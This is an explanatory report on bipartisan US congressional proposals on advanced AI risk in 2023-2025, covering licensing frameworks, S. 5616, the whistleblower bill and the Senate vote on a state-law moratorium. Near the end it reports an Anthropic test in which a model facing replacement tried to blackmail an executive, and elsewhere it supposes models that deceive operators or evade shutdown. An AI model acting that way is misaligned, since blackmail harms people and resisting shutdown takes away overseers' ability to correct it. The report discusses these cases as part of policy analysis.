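# Bipartisan proposals in the US Congress on advanced AI risk in 2025

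## What Congress had done about advanced AI before 2025

In 2025 a few Republicans and Democrats in the United States Congress proposed laws to keep very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing catastrophes or escaping human control. The most far-reaching proposal, S. 2938, came from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. It would require developers to put advanced models through a federal safety evaluation before those models enter commerce, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Over the previous two years, Congress had held hearings and forums and produced a framework, a roadmap and at least one detailed bill, but it had passed no law that put safety duties on the companies building the most powerful models.

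### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer trains such a model by running vast amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers until the outputs improve. The developer can count the arithmetic operations this takes, and lawmakers have used that count to set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply. Federal proposals often use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

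A compute threshold is appealing because a company can work out how much computation a model will use before training ends, whereas nobody knows what the model can do until someone tests it. But computation only loosely tracks ability, and better training methods can produce an equally capable model below the threshold.

An evaluation is a structured test that directly checks a model for dangerous abilities or behavior. It often includes red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get the model to do harm. A tester might check whether a model gives a novice more help with a dangerous pathogen than the novice could find without the model.

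Most of what Congress drafted on catastrophic AI risk before 2025 was about misuse, such as people using a model to design a weapon. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. Such harm can also come from loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably correct or stop. A law written for misuse may do nothing about loss of control.

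Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. Neither term has a settled test. According to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50, S. 2604, a Senate defense bill of July 2025, defines AGI by a system's potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Whether a system meets that definition depends largely on how one interprets "potential".

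### How a bill moves, and why most stop

A member introduces a bill, other members may sign on as cosponsors, and the chamber refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject. The committee chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing and whether it gets a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. A bill normally has to go through markup before it can reach the floor. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda, which is how most bills end.

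In the Senate, AI bills that assign work to the Commerce Department usually go to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the committee in 2025, according to the roster printed with its *AI've Got a Plan* (2025).

In the Senate, opponents of a bill can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so an ordinary bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party even if every Republican backed it. Budget reconciliation bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule, but their provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. The House passes bills by simple majority. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

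Because so few bills pass this way, members attach measures that would never get floor time on their own to larger bills. Their favorite is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which organized federal support for AI research and put no safety duties on developers, became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021.

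Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of it expires. A sponsor must then reintroduce the bill and start over. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The 2025 proposals belong to the 119th, which ends on 3 January 2027.

### A licensing plan and a roadmap

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, released a one-page "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", published by Blumenthal's office. Its main proposal was to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models (the page's example is OpenAI's GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These companies would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment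 testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to keep the industry from capturing its regulator.

Under the other proposals on the page, people harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI companies. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China and Russia. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system.

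Little of this concerned catastrophic risk. The two senators singled out sexual deepfakes of real people, child sexual abuse material and election interference for direct prohibition, and mentioned neither biological weapons nor loss of control. But the framework did include registration, testing before release, and a permission that the government could withhold, all of which later proposals on catastrophic risk would need.

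Blumenthal presented the plan at a hearing the following week. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," he said, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but no licensing bill followed in 2023 or 2024. He argued that existing consumer protection law did not remove the need for specific rules on AI, just as airline safety laws did not remove the need for rules on medical devices. He said his own nightmare was mass unemployment, which he conceded the framework did not directly address.

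Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, formed a working group with three colleagues from both parties. In the fall of 2023, the group held nine closed "Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first forum, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. A later forum covered safeguarding against AI risks.

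The result was the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap released on 15 May 2024. Its most concrete figure was for spending, at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. The four senators went further than the 2023 framework in naming dangers but proposed much weaker requirements. Their introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios". In the national security chapter, they acknowledged that nobody agrees on what AGI is or when it would count as achieved, and they asked committees to define it with experts, estimate its likelihood and the size of the risks, and base policy on the answers.

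The senators urged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards, but did not propose making this a requirement. They left committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", a question Hawley and Blumenthal had already answered. They also leaned away from pure compute thresholds. They wanted a regime focused on what systems can do, with proxy measures used only where tests could not yet measure abilities directly.

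The roadmap got a cool reception. The privacy professionals' association IAPP found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in it (*U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*). In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) recorded mostly criticism, with some praise from industry, including from IBM's chief executive. The critics had a point, since the roadmap was not binding. Still, it listed AGI among the issues Senate committees should work on, and two Republicans put their names to it.

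### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The first detailed proposal came from a different group of senators. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine wrote to the leaders of the working group. They proposed federal oversight of frontier models, limited to what they called extreme risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with such risks. The framework left open which agency would oversee the models, and the senators asked for comments by 17 May.

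Eight months later, on 19 December 2024, Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, as cosponsors. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official.

The bill applied to models that met three conditions. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations. The model had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose or designed for outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It also had to be accessible to users in the United States. The sponsors described these as models "still yet to be developed", so by their account, the bill covered no model then on the market.

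The review would have worked like this:

1. The office designs an evaluation, within a year of the law's enactment. It first sets a baseline, namely how able a person is to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat *without* a covered model. The evaluation then measures how far the model raises the danger above that baseline.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends in the results before deployment.
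3. The office may open a review, which it has to finish within 90 days. It scores the results against a standard rubric and decides whether the developer has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs.
4. If the answer is no, the office may prohibit deployment. It has to explain why, and the developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. Other breaches would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

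The sponsors presented this as light-touch. Their summary, in the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, calls the evaluation a "take-home test" and compares the process to CFIUS, the interagency committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. The sponsors also promised a presumption of approval. The bill doesn't use that phrase, but its default works that way, because a developer that has tested its model and notified the office may release the model unless the office forbids it. The text does not expressly require the developer to wait out the 90 days, though regulations could have added that requirement.

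A second layer of requirements focused on hardware. Owners of the largest data centers would have to report the facilities' locations. The cutoff was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to pass the 10^26 threshold in under twelve days at full capacity. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers. Developers would have to meet federal cybersecurity standards to protect their model weights, the trained numbers that would let a thief run the model.

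Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed the bill in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as the first comprehensive legislation on the existential risks from AI. That seems generous, because the bill expressly barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond the five listed threats. A model that deceived its operators or resisted shutdown would have raised no issue under the U.S. Senate text unless the behavior also amounted to a cyber risk. The bill defined "deploy" as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a model that a company kept for its own use would not have triggered a review. The bill came closest to addressing loss of control with a study, every two years, of unforeseen challenges and new risks.

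Romney's description of the risks had also narrowed, from national security "and our humanity at large" in the spring to national security alone in his December statement. He may have been trying to appeal to the incoming administration. He said he hoped the bill would be a starting point for Congress and the new administration.

Romney introduced the bill fifteen days before the Congress ended and he retired. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a tracker page from the American Institute of Physics, lists introduction as its only action. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI policy linked to Georgetown University, marks it as defunct. Romney's four cosponsors stayed in the Senate, and Moran kept his seat on the Commerce Committee, which would have handled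 a new version, but none of them appears to have reintroduced the bill in 2025.

### January and February 2025

The federal obligations that existed came from the executive branch. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training of models that used more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their red-team tests. Congress had never written those duties into law, so a new president could end them by revoking the order.

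Donald Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The same order revoked other orders and memoranda from his predecessor, and Trump later put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He formally notified the Speaker of the House of the AI revocation in March, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

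On the day of the repeal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at an apparently much lower cost. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Three days after the repeal, he signed another order, which made American "dominance" in AI the stated aim of federal policy and gave his staff 180 days to write an action plan. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned against heavy regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

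The AI Safety Institute, the small Commerce Department office that would have advised developers under Romney's bill, continued to test models with companies' voluntary cooperation after the change of administration. In June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

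## January to July 2025: a whistleblower bill and the vote on state AI laws

In the first half of 2025, Congress mostly treated AI as a race to win. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on how to beat China, and the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In May, senators from both parties introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers to the public. Then, in the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ten-year moratorium. Most of the reasons members gave were not about AI safety, and many of the senators who voted to strike the moratorium had backed or tolerated it days earlier.

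### The Commerce Committee hearing of 8 May

Ted Cruz called four witnesses to testify, all industry executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation.

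Cruz opened by saying that the country faced a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He credited America's success with the internet to the light regulation of the 1990s, including a moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998. Cruz said the moratorium was for ten years, but the original law set three, and Congress later extended it. He faulted Biden's AI order for portraying the technology as dangerous and laying the groundwork for audits and risk assessments. He considered even government "guidance documents" to be disguised regulation, and he thought companies that had supported such measures were foolish.

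He then asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said it would be "disastrous". Su agreed, Smith warned against preapproval requirements "including at state levels", and Intrator said that a patchwork of rules would cause friction.

Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman's explanation was mostly about the data, chips and infrastructure that developers need and his worry that governments would set standards too early, which had little to do with approval. He gave a better argument later, when Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI launches products later in the European Union because of a "long process before a model can go out", which leaves users there months behind. That delay is a real drawback of reviewing models before release. Neither he nor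 the senators discussed what a review might catch, so the hearing did little to settle whether reviews would be worth the delay.

Cruz also wrongly said that his main example, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, had been "overwhelmingly defeated". Both chambers of the state legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Altman's answer was a big change from his last appearance, in May 2023, when he told Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable models. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the new testimony "a notable shift in posture" for Altman and some of his peers. He was also speaking to different senators this time, and Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described them as largely friendly and deferential.

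Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said he didn't think anyone "even on this side of the dais" was proposing European-style preapproval. That may have been true of the committee, but Hawley and Blumenthal, who did not sit on it, had proposed licensing in 2023 and would propose mandatory federal evaluation in September. Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said no, and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

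Voluntary testing got a much warmer reception. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether independent evaluations, "done voluntarily", could help check a company's own tests. Altman said outside testers were already a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found problems the company missed. In a later written answer, he praised OpenAI's work with the AI Safety Institute as a good model of voluntary partnership. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, said he had reintroduced the bipartisan TEST AI Act the day before to improve the government's ability to test AI systems. There was some agreement that outsiders should test models, but the witnesses objected to giving the government the power to refuse approval.

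Loss of control barely came up. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better about *Terminator* and Skynet knowing that the witnesses were "behind the wheel". John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Altman about the singularity, the idea that AI could start improving itself so fast that nobody could foresee the result. Altman said AI tools would start helping to create their successors, that people did not yet fully understand where this would go, and that it called for "humility and some caution". Fetterman replied that the witnesses' work would transform society and ended his questions there.

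Altman wrote in his prepared statement that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, and that the abilities behind AGI's benefits would also "create new risk areas". No senator at the hearing asked him what those were. The most pointed question about a future ability came in writing after the hearing, when Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether Congress should ban "superhuman persuasion" by AI. Altman had predicted that this ability would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. He replied that OpenAI had robust guardrails and designed its models not to have an agenda, but he took no position on a ban.

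Cruz used the word "catastrophic" that day to describe losing the AI race to China, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Schatz also sent Altman a written question about whether AI employees should be encouraged to raise concerns about threats to national security. Altman answered that OpenAI's employees should feel free to raise concerns without fear of reprisal, and that the company had a policy saying so. On 15 May, Schatz cosponsored a bill that would give AI employees a legal right to raise such concerns without reprisal.

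The lead sponsor was Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee and had worked on whistleblower law since the 1980s. His interest in AI companies went back to 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment agreements. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the agreements required workers to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and made them give up whistleblower compensation. Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements that year. OpenAI says it has fixed them.

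The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. It sets no compute threshold, so it would cover a contractor at a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as an engineer at a frontier developer.

The bill would protect people who report either of two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An example would be poor protection of a frontier model's weights.
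- An "AI violation", which is a breach of federal law connected with AI, *or* a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The part after the "or" matters most for catastrophic risk. Federal law put no safety duties on the companies building frontier models, so an employee who discovered something alarming might have had no violation to report. If an engineer found that a model gave a novice real help with a pathogen, and her managers decided to release the model anyway, the bill would bar the company from firing her for telling a senator, even if the release was legal. She would be protected even if she was mistaken, as long as she reasonably believed that what she reported met the definition.

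The bill does not list particular dangers, so loss of control could count. Evidence that a model had evaded shutdown and that the company had ignored the incident seems to qualify. A general belief that superintelligence will end badly probably does not, because the danger has to be specific. That requirement is sensible for an employment law, though it would leave out some of the people most worried about where AI is heading.

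The bill would protect workers who report to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General or Congress. They could also report internally to a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The protection would not cover taking concerns to journalists or posting them online.

If an employer retaliated, the worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The Labor Department would handle complaints under the procedure in an existing law for airline workers, which requires the worker to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless. The airline law also gives workers only 90 days to complain, and the bill seems to adopt that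 limit.

A worker who won their case would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike securities law, under which whistleblowers can receive a share of the penalties.

The bill would also prevent any contract, policy or condition of employment from waiving these rights, and no company could require workers to go through arbitration before they seek relief. These provisions respond directly to the OpenAI episode. Senator Chris Coons's office argued in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging current and former employees from going to the government.

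The bill would make it more likely that someone outside a company hears about a danger, but it would not require the company to test a model, fix a problem or delay a release. Congress or an agency would still need the power and the will to act. The bill's limited scope probably helped it attract sponsors. Grassley's first cosponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Schatz. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined later. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, led a companion bill.

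Because the bill is about employment, the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions rather than Senator Chuck Grassley's Judiciary Committee. Hawley was the only one of the labor committee's 23 members who had signed on by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025). Grassley's office reported in *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, in support of the bill. As of May 2026, BillTrack50 still listed the referral of 15 May 2025 as the last action, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) still listed the bill as in committee in July. If Congress doesn't pass the bill, it will expire when the 119th Congress ends.

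### How the moratorium got into the budget bill

At the end of the May hearing, Cruz had asked the witnesses whether they would support "a 10-year learning period on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation" or some other form of preemption (a federal law overriding or barring state laws). Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period was, but that a single, light federal approach sounded great to him. Smith said yes, and added that the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". This seems to conflict with his earlier warning about preapproval, though he may only have meant that states should stay out of these areas.

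Three days later, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their part of President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions such as laws that make AI easier to deploy. There was no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. On 22 May, the House passed the package by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present.

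The clause then had a problem with Senate rules, because the package was a reconciliation bill and a plain ban on enforcing state laws looked more like policy than budgeting. On 5 June, Cruz's committee released a version that instead tied a ten-year moratorium to $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The program pays for internet connections in places that lack them.

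By the time of the vote, a state that kept regulating AI would have lost access only to the new $500 million, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Most coverage still called the clause a ban, but a state like California might willingly have given up its share of the money, which averaged $10 million a state. Opponents feared that the wording would also put the program's existing grants, about $42 billion, at risk.

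By late June, it was unclear whether Cruz had the votes, and he negotiated with Blackburn. Over the last weekend of the month, they agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five. The new version exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That condition could have made much of the exemption ineffective, because companies could argue in court that almost any requirement was an undue burden.

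Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise had momentum until Blackburn backed out. On the evening of 30 June, she joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in sponsoring an amendment to strike the clause. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also sponsored it.

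By then the Senate was in a "vote-a-rama", an overnight session in which senators offer one amendment after another to a budget bill. Cruz withdrew the compromise and, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, blamed its failure on people and groups who "hated the moratorium", including China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader. He did not mention the Republican governors, state legislators and attorneys general who had also opposed it.

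Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m., and voting was under way five minutes later (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). At 4:24, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with Cruz voting for it. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who also opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only no vote.

The Senate passed the rest of the package later that day, with Vice President Vance breaking a tie. The House accepted the Senate's text, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

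### Why members objected

Blackburn stressed the protection of children most when explaining why she abandoned the deal. She said the clause could let Big Tech go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own online protections before blocking the states'. Parents of children who had died after harm online made a similar appeal to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, called the moratorium a license to sell dangerous products "with impunity" (PBS, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). These complaints concerned products already on the market, such as chatbots that form relationships with teenagers.

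Blackburn was concerned for creators largely because of Tennessee, which had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024. The act protects people's voices from unauthorized AI imitation, and Nashville's music industry did not want to lose it. After the May hearing, she had also asked Altman in writing about a related issue, whether he wanted America to treat intellectual property more as China does.

Many Republicans objected on states' rights grounds. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a letter against the moratorium from a majority of the party's governors, and after the vote she called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors". According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republican senators resisted because they thought their states had good AI rules, and some because they disliked the threat to broadband grants.

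Cantwell's reasons were closer to ordinary consumer protection. She said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that states could fight robocalls and deepfakes and write safety laws for self-driving cars. She also hoped the vote would clear the way for a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

The clearest objection about unknown future capabilities came from Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican in the House. On 3 June, she wrote on X that she had voted for the package without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and that she would have voted no if she had known. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said it was dangerous to restrict the states for ten years when nobody knew what AI would be able to do by then. On the 22 May tally, a no vote from her would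 have defeated the bill, though party leaders might have found another vote to replace hers.

Greene's second argument, the one that connects the moratorium to catastrophic risk, is a good one. Ten years is a very long time to suspend laws on a technology whose leading developer expected AGI within four. Jack Clark of Anthropic made much the same case at a House hearing in June, in reply to Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican worried about a patchwork of state laws. According to thezvi's summary in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Clark said that he also wanted a federal framework, but that powerful AI was coming soon and a moratorium without one would just create a vacuum.

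AI safety advocates also campaigned against the clause. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, they and state and local lawmakers called it a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability. So people who worried about catastrophic risk were one part of a large coalition. The senators who led the amendment talked mainly about children, musicians and scam calls.

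### What 99 to 1 can show

The size of the majority is weak evidence of how many senators had opposed the moratorium on its merits. On 28 June, 51 senators, all Republicans, had voted to take up the package with the moratorium in it. Three days later, all 51 voted to remove it. The first vote was mostly about taxes and spending, so it doesn't prove that they liked the moratorium, but it does show that they, including Blackburn and Hawley, had been prepared to accept it.

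Cruz is the clearest example of a senator who voted with the 99 but did not oppose preemption. He had promoted the idea in May, rewritten it in June and negotiated to save it on the final weekend.

The number of Republicans needed to remove the clause is a better guide. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, four Republicans were enough for a majority. Blackburn and Collins sponsored the amendment. Hawley had already argued that federalism meant letting states try different approaches, and other Republicans had also complained. Once Blackburn withdrew from the deal, the clause was probably going to fail. A vote to keep it would then only have put the remaining Republicans on record against their own governors and grieving parents.

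Party leaders also had a reason to want the clause gone. Removing it eliminated a major sticking point for conservatives who were uneasy about voting for the budget bill, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The bill ended up passing on a tie-break, so losing one more supporter over AI would have defeated it.

The lopsided tally mostly reflects the last few hours before the vote. The same tally on the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, with its five-year limit and its exemptions for children and creators, would be stronger evidence of concern about AI. Senators would have had to choose between addressing only the specific harms the exemptions covered and letting states regulate AI more broadly. The Senate never held that vote, and nobody knows how it would have gone.

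The vote shows that preempting state AI laws with nothing to replace them was politically toxic by the end of June, including among Republicans. It also shows that a few Republicans would break with their committee chairman, and with a provision in the president's main bill, over the AI industry. The second point may matter more for later proposals, because two of those Republicans, Blackburn and Hawley, had also sponsored the whistleblower bill. But the vote does not show whether 99 senators, or even 20, would have supported federal testing of frontier models. Cantwell wanted a federal framework, and Blackburn's statement left room for preemption once Congress had passed protections for children and privacy.

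The vote mattered more for catastrophic risk than the motives behind it would suggest. The House's version would have stopped states from enforcing safety laws for frontier models, as well as laws on deepfakes and chatbots. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns about such risks. California could put the law into force because Congress had not barred it, although supporters of preemption tried again in December.

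## The June 2025 House hearing on China and superintelligence

On 25 June 2025, six days before the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill, a House committee held a hearing on how to stay ahead of China in AI. Four of the 14 members who spoke, two from each party, raised the danger that no one might be able to control the most powerful systems, whichever country built them. One witness asked Congress for a classified federal program to test for this danger. The committee's senior Democrat said he was working on a bill to keep AGI off the market until it was safe, but he does not appear to have introduced it.

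The House's select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing. It investigates and makes recommendations but cannot mark up bills. In *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), the committee promised to examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes". The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), lists eight Republicans and eight Democrats as present. Two of them, Republican Carlos Gimenez and Democrat Greg Stanton, did not speak.

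### Mark Beall's two races

Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. One was commercial, a contest for economic, military and diplomatic advantage in which AI was the newest tool. The other was to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems.

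If Beall is right about that, the first country to build superintelligence would endanger itself along with its rival, because its own engineers couldn't control the system. But his examples of disaster didn't quite fit this argument. He spoke of AI "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" destroying power grids, creating incurable viruses and emptying bank accounts. Those are mostly cases of misuse. A government could reduce that risk by staying ahead and guarding its models well, but neither would help much if its own developers couldn't control the models.

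Beall grouped his recommendations under "protect, promote, and prepare". To protect American technology, he wanted Congress to stop AI chip smuggling. He cited an estimate by two think tanks that about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, had reached China illegally in the previous year. To promote American technology, he wanted deregulation, faster adoption by the military and intelligence agencies, and exports to allies. Most Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee could have endorsed these first two groups of recommendations in May.

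Under "prepare", Beall urged Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for the risk of losing control of them and the risk of their use as weapons. He said members needed the data to make informed choices for the public. In his opening statement, he did not say which agency would run the program, whether companies would have to hand over their models, or what would happen if a model did badly. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, introduced that September, would settle those questions by creating a similar but mandatory program.

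There is good reason to classify some of this work, because testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires knowing the correct answers, which nobody should publish. Secrecy makes less sense for work on loss of control, because outside researchers have found many of the known problems and would want to check the government's results. A classified program would also leave the public relying on members of Congress to tell them if something went wrong.

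Beall's last recommendation was a narrow dialogue with China if "very powerful and uncontrollable" systems appeared close. The two governments would discuss limits on superintelligence and ways to verify them, while competing as hard as before on everything else. The weakness of this plan is its timing, because inspections and monitoring equipment take years to negotiate, and a government that waits for clear signs of danger may have no time left to put them in place. Beall seemed to recognize this problem, telling one member later in the hearing that with exponential change, governments always act either too early or too late.

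### What Anthropic asked for

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, argued in his written *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that America can win the race to powerful AI, and that winning is "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also has to get safety right. By powerful AI he meant something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he told the committee developers might be able to build by late 2026 or early 2027. In May, Altman had told the Senate only that he expected AGI before Trump left office in January 2029. Both men's companies benefit if people believe their products will soon be extraordinarily capable, but Clark used his forecast to argue for more oversight.

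Clark said that bad actors could use AI systems to do harm and that the systems could also do things their creators never intended. As an example of the second risk, he described an Anthropic test in which the company's newest model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said models from every major developer did similar things in tests, but he stressed that the scenario was extreme and that nobody had seen such behavior in real use.

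He wanted Congress to strengthen export controls on chips, speed up the government's own use of AI, and invest in CAISI's ability to test models. He said the tests should cover threats to national security as well as "further afield" problems such as the blackmail. That was broader than Romney's 2024 bill, which listed five threats.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, pointed out that CAISI's testing was voluntary. He asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory checks by a third party, even if the checks only confirmed that a company was following its own standards. Clark said it was too early. He said companies and the government should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year, and could then consider whether voluntary testing was enough.

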